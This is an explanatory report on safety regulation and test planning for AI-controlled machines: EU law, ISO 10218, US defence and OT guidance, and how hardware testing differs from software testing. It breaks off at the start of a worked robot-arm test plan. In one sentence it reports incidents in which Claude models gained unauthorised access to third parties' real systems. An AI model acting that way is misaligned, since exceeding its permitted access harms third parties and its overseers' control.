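The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a directive from 2006. IBF Solutions lists a correction that moved its start date from 14 to 20 January 2027, and some older articles still give the earlier date. Machines that lawfully reach the market under the old directive before the new start date may stay on sale.

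A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a factory that assembles its own robot cell has the same duties as a firm that sells one. The regulation excludes aircraft, most road vehicles, military machines, and machines designed specially for research and temporary use in a laboratory, so it would not cover the X-62A or Uber's test car. A laboratory that hangs a commercially sold humanoid from a hoist probably can't rely on the research exclusion, because the maker did not design that model for temporary laboratory use.

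The duties begin when a machine is first placed on the market or put into service, meaning first used for its intended purpose. Safety during earlier test runs falls mostly under workplace law. The regulation therefore gives a test team a good idea of what it must be able to show when testing ends, but much less help with protecting people during the tests.

The manufacturer's main duty before service is to assess the machine's risks. The manufacturer sets the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of an injury, and decides whether to reduce it. Risks must be reduced in a fixed order, first by designing the hazard out, then by adding protection such as guards, and then by informing users about the remaining risk. The Air Force Test Center ranks its precautions in much the same way.

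For a machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must also cover hazards that could arise later as the behaviour changes. It only has to cover changes that the manufacturer intends and hazards that the manufacturer can foresee when it sells the machine, so it does not have to include hazards that arise because a controller adapts in a way nobody expected.

The regulation also has requirements for control systems that a team can turn into acceptance criteria:

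- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- The manufacturer must make it possible to keep records of safety-related decisions for one year, and of interventions and safety software versions for five years.

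The first requirement does not include a numerical threshold. For the robot arm, the team might send 1,000 commands with targets outside the marked space during the hardware-in-the-loop test and require the filter to reject them all.

An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may back up other protection but not replace it. The regulation exempts machines on which such a stop would not lessen the risk. A manufacturer of balancing robots might try to use this exemption because the robots fall when power is cut, but a stop that lowers the robot in a controlled way would satisfy the rule better. Designers must also try to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is the kind of work Uber gave its safety driver.

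### When an outside body has to assess the machine

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* identifies six categories that need assessment by a notified body, a third party that national authorities have approved. Two involve machine learning. The first covers safety components sold separately that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to perform a safety function. The second covers machines with such systems built in, but the notified body assesses only those systems.

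A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A learned camera system that stops the arm when a person approaches performs a safety function, but the AI that moves foam blocks behind a fence does not, as long as the fence and a conventional filter provide the protection. The filter may be on a second list, which includes logic units for safety functions. Manufacturers may assess products on that list themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards whose references the EU has published, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

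A manufacturer that needs a notified body can choose between three procedures. The body can examine the design of a representative machine, after which the manufacturer checks that production matches it. It can approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system. Or it can examine each machine individually, which suits a single robot cell. Examining one design is poorly suited to a system that is retrained often, because the evidence concerns the version the body examined. A team that updates its agents almost daily, as the X-62A team did, would have to settle in advance which changes need fresh approval.

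The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear how many AI systems these two categories cover. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common models that developers train beforehand and then freeze (Cristal Standards, 2025). The wording favours the narrower reading, since "self-evolving" would add nothing if every trained model qualified. But the reasons for requiring outside assessment support the broader one. The regulation allows that requirement for categories of serious risk where harmonised standards are missing or methods of risk assessment are uncertain, and both can be true of a frozen neural network. A manufacturer with a learned safety function should therefore ask a notified body whether the requirement applies before it builds a test programme around self-assessment.

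A software update after sale can also make someone else legally responsible. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. To count, the change must be unplanned by the manufacturer, create a hazard or increase a risk, and require certain new protective measures. For example, a factory might install a model that drives the arm at 1 metre per second instead of 250 mm per second, which increases the stopping distance from 56 to 600 mm, using the figures from the first section. If the factory then needs a new light curtain and has to alter the safety control system to connect it, the update probably counts. A retrained model that stays within the same speed and space limits probably doesn't, even if it behaves quite differently.

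### How the regulation fits with the amended AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats AI safety components as high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment. Its detailed requirements were due to apply to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. However, a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly.

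The requirements will return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them to that regulation's safety requirements, and the additions must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that manufacturers should, in principle, no longer need two separate conformity assessments, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

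The Machinery Regulation therefore applies without the added AI requirements for up to 18 months from January 2027, though its existing safety requirements still apply in full. Manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation itself. Before the text was final, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that manufacturers still have to assess risks against current technical standards and, to avoid liability, consider the state of science and technology.

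The July amendments also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that only improves performance, convenience or quality control does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Keeping the arm's filter and fence independent of the AI is therefore legally useful as well as technically sound. If they protect people whatever the AI does, the manufacturer can argue that an AI failure would endanger nobody. That argument is much weaker if the filter relies on the same camera as the AI.

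Another new provision, Article 60a, comes closest to legally requiring a test plan. It lets EU countries permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machines and certain other products before they go on sale. A country that permits such tests must require the developer to agree on a testing plan with the responsible authority. Through its references to the AI Act's existing rules, Article 60a also requires qualified people to oversee the test. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger at once or suspend the test.

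Those references omit the existing requirement that people can reverse and disregard the AI's decisions. The omission is understandable for machines because nobody can reverse a collision, but it means that the testing plan has to prevent harm that can't be undone. Each country can choose whether to adopt the provision, so developers first need to check whether the country where they plan to test has done so.

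### ISO 10218 and the finished robot installation

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO published a new edition of both parts in 2025. The standard is not a law, but buyers can require it in contracts, and regulators can refer to it. In the EU, it gives a presumption of conformity only if the Official Journal lists the relevant edition, so manufacturers should check which edition is listed.

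Part 1 is for the robot's maker, which supplies the arm without a gripper. The maker can't know how or where the arm will be used, or whether its load will be soft or sharp. It is responsible for the arm's own properties, such as its emergency stop, speed limits and joint limits, and supplies data on how long the arm takes to stop. Part 2 is for the integrator, who adds the gripper, load, fence and connections to other machines. The integrator assesses the risks of the whole installation and decides which safety functions it needs.

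This division can leave a gap when a third company supplies the AI. The robot maker may never have seen the model, and the integrator may not know how it was trained or how often it will change. The contract should specify who tests each new version and who can block its installation.

The integrator then has to verify and validate the safety functions. Verification checks that a function meets its specification, while validation checks that it protects people in the actual installation. The methods include inspection, measurement, practical tests, observation of the machine in operation, and review of drawings and the risk assessment. For the arm, the work could include:

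1. Opening the gate in the fence while the arm is moving and checking that it stops.
2. Measuring the stopping distance at the highest permitted speed, with the heaviest load and the arm fully extended.
3. Disconnecting a sensor cable to check that the fault leads to a safe state.
4. Checking that the arm can't restart until someone outside the fence resets it.

With a conventional program, the integrator can concentrate on the path the arm will follow. A learned controller can move the arm along a different path after any change in lighting or block position, so the integrator should validate the safety functions across the whole space the arm can reach, including positions it never entered during the acceptance trials.

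These tests can't show how rarely a safety function fails. On industrial robots, engineers commonly require such functions to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the zero-failure rule in the previous section, showing this with test runs alone would take about three million hours, or more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from component data and the circuit's design, then deliberately create faults to check that the circuit responds as designed. This is much harder for a neural network, such as a humanoid's balance controller, than for relays and switches.

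For robots that need active control to stay upright, ISO is still drafting the separate standard ISO 25785-1.

### The US defence guidebook

The Department of Defense published its guidebook on testing autonomous systems in September 2025. The department states that the guidebook "is not a directive" and leaves organisational roles and responsibilities to other documents. The guidebook does not cover simple automatic systems, software that advises people without acting physically, or commercial systems not intended for military use. Binding rules come from documents that the guidebook summarises, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Testers at bases such as Edwards must also follow the Air Force's own safety policies.

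The department argues that when a system acts physically without human control, safety responsibilities and risks move from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A human pilot can handle a situation that the requirements left out, but without a pilot, someone has to anticipate it. An engineer who decides not to simulate soft sand for a rover drive has therefore made a safety decision, even if it looked like a scheduling decision. This argument is about engineering, not legal liability; in the Tempe case, the only person convicted was the safety driver.

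For hazard analysis, the guidebook includes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Hobbs and colleagues used for their formation flight. The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent, then maps who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, the team asks what would happen if the system gave it in the wrong situation, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or applied it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the team looks for what could cause each of these errors.

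STPA can find hazards in a system where nothing is broken. Engineers had programmed Uber's software to wait one second before braking. A search for broken parts would have missed this hazard, but asking "What if the brake command comes too late?" leads directly to it.

The guidebook's methods for planning tests also include failure-path testing, in which engineers create a failure and follow its consequences to the end. For the distillation column, they could freeze the level reading in a simulator. They would check whether the AI responds badly, whether a fixed limit stops it, and whether the alarm reaches an operator. They would also check whether that operator can bring the column back under control, because a test that ended at the alarm would miss a poor handover.

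An assurance case brings the results together in a structured argument, with a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each. The claim "The arm cannot strike anyone outside the fence" might rest on the measured stopping distance, tests of the filter and proof that the safety settings have not changed. Waymo's safety case is an example. An assurance case makes gaps easier to find, but the people who write one usually want the system approved and may look mainly for supporting evidence. A reviewer should ask which result would make the claim false, then check whether anyone looked for it.

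The department lists subjective or untestable requirements among the common difficulties in current practice, and warns that AI components can perform in unknown ways in untested situations. Having many methods does not solve either problem, so teams still have to write measurable acceptance criteria and restrict the operating envelope to conditions they have tested.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

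Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes such as water treatment, traffic signals and chemical production. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its Australian counterpart. The agencies encourage owners and operators of critical infrastructure to follow the advice but do not require it.

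They recommend trying the AI on test infrastructure before using it in the working plant, if possible. Owners should test it for effects on safety, including delays and problems with older equipment, as they would with any new control system. After installation, owners should also check it regularly, because a model can become less accurate when the process changes. That advice would have applied at Yokkaichi after the maintenance shutdown.

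The agencies advise owners to limit how far AI actively controls a plant without a human in the loop. They add that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Some engineers would count the operators' monitoring at Yokkaichi as having a human in the loop, while others use the term only when a human approves each action. A test plan should specify which meaning it uses, because operators who only monitor can at best correct a bad command, not prevent it as they could if their approval were required.

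The fallback should be traditional automation or manual control. The agencies warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and they recommend training people to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. This matters most where manual control is the only fallback, as with the two valves at Yokkaichi.

A fictional example in the guidance shows how hard it is to write good acceptance criteria. A company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. It sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, but it can't measure these until the AI has been in use for some time. Its limit of 80% of network capacity for collecting data would work as a criterion before service. The requirement that false alarms be "rare" needs a number to be testable, such as "at most two false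 alarms in a 90-day trial". The team would also need a limit on missed failures, because a system with its alarms switched off would meet the limit on false alarms.

### Acceptance criteria, precautions and independent observers

| Document | Acceptance criteria | Precautions | Independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements, many without numbers | Safer design first, then protection, then information | A notified body for certain safety functions that use machine learning |
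| ISO 10218:2025 | Checks of each safety function in the finished installation | Guards, monitored stops, and limits on speed, force and space | Mainly the integrator's own checks, which a buyer can have someone else review |
| US defence guidebook | Derived by the team from the mission and the system | Hazard analysis, failure-path testing and runtime assurance | Government test teams independent of the developer |
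| Joint guidance on AI in industrial plant | Set by the owner for each use | Test infrastructure, limits on AI control, and a fallback | Technical and cybersecurity experts, who may work for the owner |

None of these documents can set a pass mark such as 48 of 50 blocks landing within 10 mm of the target, because that depends on what the customer needs. They help most with limits that protect people, and less with damage to the machine. A test that breaks ten grippers behind a strong fence could be acceptable under the Machinery Regulation and still ruin the project, so the team needs its own stop criterion for damage and a budget for spare parts.

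ISO 10218 is the most useful of the four for writing precautions for a robot arm, because an integrator can turn it into a list of physical checks. The defence guidebook is better for finding unfamiliar hazards, so it makes sense to use both, even for a civilian robot.

"Independent" means something different in each row. A notified body judges whether a product meets legal requirements, but it does not attend every test. A government test team has no product to sell, though it may still feel pressure from a programme's schedule. The safety observer and the witness are present during testing, and a company has to fill both roles itself even if it has a certificate from a notified body.

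### Do the existing rules suit learned controllers?

The EU replaced the 2006 directive partly because of doubts about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. Many engineers and companies nevertheless think that established machine-safety rules are enough if the safety functions stay separate from the AI. A fence stops a robot whether the fault is in its training or its programming, and the integrator can test the fence, the force limit and the emergency stop without understanding the neural network. The X-62A team relied on this principle when it flew unproven agents with much older safety trips in place.

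Industry also has a practical argument for keeping AI rules inside the laws for each type of product. Machine safety specialists are probably better placed than general AI regulators to judge a robot cell, and one assessment costs less than two. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE called for extending this approach to machinery, and EU lawmakers adopted the extension in July. The argument can be sound even though the association represents companies that would benefit from lower costs.

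Critics can answer that the older approach assumes a predictable machine. A risk assessment starts with the machine's limits and foreseeable hazards, but a learned controller may fail in a way nobody listed. Separate safety functions help only if someone has specified the right limit, and the Guardrails monitor on the X-62A had no limit for nearby aircraft.

A learned controller can also trigger its safety monitor more often than a conventional program would. Suppose the monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If a conventional program gives one such command a year, the monitor will miss one about every 1,000 years. If a learned controller gives ten a day, the same monitor will miss one about every 100 days. Only the first machine is acceptably safe. A test plan should therefore measure how often the AI triggers the monitor and limit that rate, even if the monitor catches every dangerous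 command during the test.

The most serious difficulty is that in some machines the task and the safety function are inseparable. A car on a public road has to recognise pedestrians both to drive well and to avoid killing them. In the Tempe crash, the car was within its speed limit and on its planned route, so a simple limit on speed or route would not have helped. A walking humanoid has a similar problem, because the controller that moves it also keeps it from falling on people.

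The existing rules are therefore a good basis for an arm behind a fence, if the team tests the protection against the AI's actual behaviour. They are much less adequate for machines that share space with people and depend on learned perception. If a learned detector must stop an arm whenever someone approaches, 2,995 trials without a miss would only support a miss rate below 0.1%. With 20 approaches a day, that could still mean one miss every 50 days. Such a team should keep a conventional laser scanner or pressure mat in the circuit, even if the learned detector has passed every test.

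## How testing a machine differs from testing software

Many methods for testing AI-controlled machines, including the international template for test documents, come from software engineering. They work less well on hardware, as comparing the same mistake in a database and in a robot arm shows.

Suppose an AI agent converts a height of 12 centimetres to millimetres and gets 12 instead of 120. If the agent maintains a warehouse database, it writes the wrong height into 4,000 product records. If it controls a robot arm, it sends the gripper to 12 mm above the bench, and the gripper hits a block 60 mm tall.

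| | Agent that edits a database | Agent that moves an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the earlier state | Load a backup | Repair or replace parts, then recalibrate |
| Cost and speed of a trial | Seconds, at almost no cost | Minutes, with staff and a machine occupied |
| Sameness of repeated trials | Identical data, though the agent's output may vary | Light, friction and positions vary too |
| Timing | A short delay usually does little harm | A late command meets a different situation |
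| Sensor error | The agent reads exactly what the database holds | Every measurement is slightly wrong |
| Wear | None | Each trial uses up some of the machine's life |
| Meaning of "stop" | End the process and cancel the unfinished change | Bring a moving mass to a safe state |
| Correction after release | Update every copy remotely | Update software remotely, but replace parts by hand |
| Who can be harmed | People who rely on the records, often far away and later | People nearby, at once, including the testers |

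### What the same error does in each case

If a software test changes 4,000 records, the team can restore them from a backup and compare the files to confirm that they match. A robot arm with a bent gripper can't be restored this exactly, because even a good repair leaves it slightly different and in need of recalibration.

If a database trial takes 2 seconds and a trial on a robot arm takes 2 minutes, 1,000 trials take about 33 minutes on the database and about 33 hours on the arm. Researchers therefore do most of their trials in simulation. *R2S-Eval* (2026) describes tests of a two-armed robot with 20 real trials and 200 simulated ones for each task. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 881,500 simulated trials, which at 2 minutes each would take one real arm more than three years of continuous running.

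The database team can start every trial from the same data. The agent may still give different answers, because many AI models choose their output partly at random. Tests of the arm have this variation too, but physical conditions also change between trials. The block may start 2 mm further left, or the motors may be warmer than before, so the team testing the arm can't easily tell whether the agent or the machine caused a different result.

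Timing matters because a reading can go stale before the agent acts on it. Suppose the database agent reads a stock level of 40, and a colleague changes it to 38 before the agent writes its update. Many databases can detect the change and reject the update. An arm has no equivalent check, so if its camera image is 0.2 seconds old and the block is on a conveyor moving at 250 mm per second, the gripper closes 50 mm behind the block.

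Language models are often too slow for such tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory devices. When a device has to act faster than the agent can reason, the agent writes a script in advance and the device runs it. This solves the speed problem, but the script can handle only events that the agent anticipated.

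Sensor errors can also hide themselves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, model an arm whose encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's angle, is off by a constant amount *δ*:

true angle ≈ commanded angle + *δ*

encoder reading = true angle − *δ* ≈ commanded angle

If the encoder reads too low by *δ* = 2 degrees and the software commands 30 degrees, the joint moves to 32 but the encoder reads 30. The command and the reading match in the log, so only something outside the joint, such as a camera, can reveal the error. If the motor controller is biased instead and the encoder is accurate, the encoder reads 32, and comparing that reading with the command reveals the fault.

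Testing a machine wears its parts. A gripper pad that lasts 20,000 grasps, for example, loses 5% of its life in a test of 1,000 trials with one grasp each, so the machine changes during the test. Software doesn't wear out, although the data and programs around it change.

A database can group changes into a transaction, so that if the process stops halfway, the old records remain intact. A robot arm can't cancel a half-finished movement in this way, and the right way to stop a machine depends on the situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the situation and pulled over instead of staying still. Pulling over is usually sensible, so tests have to include situations in which it is dangerous.

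A company can fix released software on every customer's computer within hours. It can update robots remotely too, but it can't replace a weak coupling that way. The robots will also have worn by different amounts, so a fix that works on the test machine may not work on all of them.

The wrong heights in the database could lead a worker to stack boxes dangerously a week later. That delay gives someone time to notice the mistake, but the mistake can affect people in many warehouses. The gripper can hurt only people within its reach, who during a test are usually the testers.

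### Why passing software tests does not verify the machine

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and describes four levels of test. A unit test checks one small piece of code, and an integration test checks whether the pieces work together. An end-to-end test runs the whole robot, and an acceptance test checks whether it does what its users need.

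A unit test would catch the wrong height if its author had worked out the correct height independently. But unit tests usually replace the hardware with a software stand-in to make results repeatable. Unless someone has programmed a block into the stand-in, it accepts the command to move to 12 mm and reports success.

Researchers have also written more about simulation than about tests on real robots. Of the 59 papers in the review that focus on the test environment, 43 concern simulation and 13 concern real-world testing. These counts describe published research and may not reflect what companies do.

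A part that passes its own test can still fail when it depends on another part, as happened in Anthropic's *Project Pilot*. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, tested whether AI models could write software for a drone that finds and follows a person in an office. It divided the job into five parts and reproduced each one in software so that it could repeat the tests quickly. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, reached the reference standard in four parts, including navigation, but fell short in the fifth, building a 3D model of the office from video. On the real drone, errors in the 3D model carried over into navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that the software had identified as a doorway.

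The separate tests gave some warning by identifying the weak part, but anyone who looked only at the navigation score would have expected the drone to find its way between rooms. The scores were also generous, since a model needed to reach the standard in only one of ten simulated runs. The model's average run met the standard in three parts. An acceptance criterion for a machine should use all the runs, because the damage from a bad run remains even if another run succeeds.

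People and AI can also mistake a physical fault for a software fault. When researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used Claude to run a protein test, foam in the samples caused errors. According to Anthropic, the researchers had to help Claude recognise that the cause was physical.

### When a change invalidates earlier results

A test result applies to a whole configuration, including the model, the gripper, the calibration and the firmware (the low-level software inside the devices). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly treats AI agents in general as systems that include the model, the software around it, its environment and the person or institution that gives it authority, because changing the available commands can change the results even if the model stays the same.

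Zhang and colleagues measured how much a small physical change can affect real robot arms performing four precise tasks, such as putting a cap on a marker. The average success rate was 88.8% with normal hardware, 7.5% with biased motor control and 5.0% with offset encoders, although each run allowed up to six attempts. The team introduced these faults deliberately to test a method of compensating for them, so the figures show how much such faults can reduce success but not how often they occur. The method, which lets a model adjust after its own failed attempts, raised success with biased motor control to 72.5%, but those failed attempts should still count in an acceptance test.

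Cui and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on a simulated arm. They used models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The table gives success rates for three of them, averaged over five sizes of each change:

| Change | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Controller runs at a different rate | 84.6% | 41.9% | 55.7% |
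| Calibration between camera and arm is rotated | 75.1% | 78.1% | 96.8% |
| Main camera is moved | 74.2% | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| Gripper pads are worn or oversized | 88.9% | 88.0% | 87.0% |

The models perform almost equally well on unchanged hardware but have different weaknesses. The rotated calibration barely affects X-VLA, perhaps because it outputs the position that the hand should reach and can keep correcting the remaining error. Many other models output small steps, and the errors in those steps can add up. A team therefore can't assume that a firmware update is harmless just because an earlier model still worked well after it. These results come from simulations that tested one change at a time, while real changes often happen together.

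Which tests the team should repeat depends on what changed. A heavier gripper alters the stopping distance and contact force, so the team should measure both before it repeats any task. New firmware can alter delays, so the team should test the stop circuit again. After recalibration, the team can have the arm touch several marked points at low speed to confirm that it goes where the software sends it. If the model is replaced, the team should repeat the simulation stage.

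Testers should run a few task trials after every change. Ten trials will almost certainly reveal a collapse like the one Zhang and colleagues measured. They are much less likely to reveal a fall in success rate from 89% to 80%, because a controller with an 80% success rate still has about a 68% chance of succeeding in at least eight of them.

### Project Fetch and a robot that did as instructed

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, programmed four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team first steered its robot with the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect its own computers to the robot, read its sensors and write a program to steer it. Finally, the robot had to find and fetch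 the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On four programming tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. Much of the difference came from connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude followed incorrect advice from the internet and eventually got a hint from the organisers, without which the gap might have been larger. That team was faster at some tasks, including writing its steering program, although the program was harder to use. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

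The experiment involved only two teams on a single day. The participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably slowed them more than it would slow other people. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

The most useful event for a test planner was a near-collision. The team using Claude told its robot to move forward at 1 metre per second for 5 seconds, but the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it damaged anything or hurt anyone. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a human arithmetic error, although Claude had written most of the program.

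An ordinary software test could have passed this program, because the robot carried out the command correctly. The missing information was the distance to the table. Anthropic's account does not mention a marked test area, a limit on how far the robot could move per command, or a dedicated safety observer. A 1-metre limit would probably have prevented the near-collision. With a remote stop, the organiser would not have had to grab the moving robot.

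The team with Claude also trained its software to recognise green balls, because its own ball was green. The software worked in testing but at first failed when the ball lay on green artificial grass. The team could have predicted that the ball would be on the grass, since the robot's task was to bring it back there.

In a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher connected the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The model did the four shared tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds, about 19 times faster than the team with Claude. It still could not fetch the ball, because its program poorly controlled the pushes on the rolling ball.

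A team needs its test plan earlier if an AI can get a robot running quickly. A beginner who takes hours to connect to a robot has time to learn about its hazards. If an AI can connect to the robot and write a working program in ten minutes, the team should finish the hazard analysis before anyone plugs in the laptop.

### Software methods that carry over, and their limits

Yang and colleagues sort the practices that make AI trustworthy by how well they transfer to physical machines. Software audits, for example, carry over unchanged, while monitoring and recovery from failure need adapting. Machines also need hardware audits.

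Version control records every change to a program and lets engineers return to an earlier version. It works equally well for model files and safety settings, but it doesn't record physical changes to the machine, such as wear on its gripper pads. Restoring an earlier model doesn't reverse those changes, so the team has to record the state of the hardware as well.

Recording the hardware and software versions used in each test run takes more work than it may seem. *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, covers ten months of tests on a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps. The robot's developer built a tool to record these versions, but its small team used it only occasionally because entering the details took too long. The paper lists 1,656 log files but only 46 test reports, although one report may cover several runs. A robot should therefore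 log its own part numbers, firmware and calibration date at the start of every run.

Automated regression tests repeat old test cases after each change to check that nothing has stopped working. In simulation, a team can run thousands overnight. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, 2020) surveyed robot developers and found that 85% used simulation for testing. Obstacles included limited realism, results that were hard to reproduce and high costs. Chur and colleagues still describe automatic pipelines for testing and releasing software as uncommon in robotics. Such a pipeline can also miss wear in a real robot arm, because the simulated arm never ages. The simulated arm can pass the same tests for years while the real one drifts away from it, unless the team updates the simulation from measurements.

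In fault injection, engineers create faults on purpose, and the result can depend on where they introduce them. Cui and colleagues added noise to the arm position reported to one model, and its success rate did not fall, probably because the model could locate the arm in the camera images. When they added the same kind of noise to the controller that moves the arm, success fell from 96% to 47% at an error of 2 cm. A team that corrupted only the reported position would wrongly conclude that the system tolerates position errors.

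Engineers can easily unplug a cable on the real machine, but they can't crack a gear in exactly the same way 50 times. Some faults would also destroy the machine on the first trial. The team has to test those faults in simulation or in a hardware-in-the-loop setup and accept the sim-to-real gap, meaning that the results may differ from how the real machine behaves.

Software companies often release an update to 1% of users first and withdraw it if errors increase. This works badly for machines. A company with 50 robots can't update 1% of them, and an update that works safely on a robot in a quiet warehouse may not do so on one beside a busy walkway. Waiting for injuries to reveal a faulty update would also be unacceptable. Developers should instead introduce the update in stages that limit the robot's speed, force and surroundings. The disinfection robot's developers tested person detection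 with the robot standing still, then with it moving, and later during the full disinfection task.

### Reversibility and reach

Some physical tests are easy to repeat, so Yang and colleagues' description of the consequences of actions by physical AI as "physically irreversible" is too broad. The quantum computer company QuEra had an AI agent develop a controller that returns a laser to its exact frequency when the laser loses it. Anthropic reports that the controller succeeds 99.3% of the time without human help. If an attempt fails, engineers mainly lose time, and they can disturb the laser and try again. Tests are almost as easy to repeat with a robot arm that moves foam blocks slowly behind a fence, especially if a cheap coupling breaks before the other parts do.

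Software can also do irreversible harm. A backup cannot make published medical records private again, and it may not recover a payment to the wrong account. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems.

Zhu and Cai point out that a short software command can affect a live bank or hospital, while even a vast simulated world may be easy to reset. How strictly a system needs to be tested therefore depends less on whether it is called software or hardware than on whether people can reverse its effects and how far they can spread before someone stops them.

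By both measures, an agent that can pay real invoices needs stricter precautions than the arm with the foam blocks. Its operating envelope could be a list of approved accounts and a maximum sum, and its safety observer could have the power to block payments without asking anyone. The risk is greatest when physical damage can spread as quickly as software. Even if one robot alone could do only limited harm, a faulty update sent to 500 robots at once can cause 500 collisions, and restoring a backup will not undo the damage.

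## A worked test plan for an AI agent running a robot arm

This plan is for a machine shop that wants an AI agent to load steel blocks into a milling machine, which cuts metal with a rotating tool. The agent is a language model that reads the job sheet and camera images, then chooses among eight commands, such as "pick up block 4" or "place the block in the vice". Conventional software converts each command into arm movements. A bad command could wreck expensive equipment even when nobody is nearby, so the plan limits damage as well as injury.

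The shop, its machines and all values are illustrative, except where the text names a source. A real team would replace them with data for its own equipment.

### Configuration, operating envelope and damage at stake

The plan applies to one exact configuration:

- **Agent:** one model version with fixed instructions, eight commands and a rule for retries.
- **Arm:** six joints, a reach of 1.3 metres, a rated load of 10 kg, and brakes that lock when the power fails.
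- **Gripper:** a mass of 3 kg, a spring that keeps it closed without power, fingertips that can give by 5 mm, and pins that break before the gripper does.
- **Workpieces:** steel blocks measuring 100 × 60 × 40 mm, each with a mass of 1.9 kg.
- **Milling machine:** an automatic door, a vice, and a spindle, the rotating shaft that holds the cutter.
- **Protection outside the AI:** a filter on a separate computer, a force sensor in the wrist that triggers a stop, and a fence whose gate stops the arm when it opens.

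Zhu and Cai count retry logic as part of the software around a model. On a moving machine, it should have its own rule, because an agent designed to try again after an error could repeat the movement that just caused a collision. In this plan, the agent may retry a failed pick once, but it may never retry after a stop.

The workpieces are also part of the configuration. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) defines a robot application to include the workpieces and the task program, so changing the shape of the blocks changes what the team is testing, even if the arm and the model stay the same.

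The operating envelope limits the arm to 1 metre per second in the open part of the fenced cell, 100 mm per second inside the milling machine, and 20 mm per second over the last 30 mm above the vice. The arm may enter the machine only when the door is open, the spindle has stopped and the spindle head is raised. It must stay at least 50 mm from the spindle. The agent can request cutting, but a conventional circuit starts the spindle only if the door is closed, the vice is at full pressure and the arm is outside.

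| Part at risk | How the agent could damage it | Illustrative cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Pushing it into the vice | $40 for fingertips, or $6,000 and two weeks for a new gripper |
| Workpiece | Dropping it, or seating it crooked so that the cut is wrong | $30 |
| Spindle | Hitting it from the side, which can dent its bearings | $20,000 and eight weeks |
| Arm joints | One hard collision, or many light ones that loosen the gears | $9,000 and four weeks |

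The spindle needs the most protection. A light blow may damage its bearings without leaving a visible mark, and the damaged bearings then produce rough surfaces weeks later. The team measures how true the spindle runs before and after any stage in which something could touch it.

ISO's standard covers protecting people while a team integrates, commissions and tests a robot, but it excludes the hazards of processing metal, such as a cutter tearing a block out of the vice. The shop has to assess those hazards separately, using the milling machine's safety documents.

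### The eight stages

| Stage | Entry condition | Acceptance criterion | Stop criterion | Precautions | Who must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
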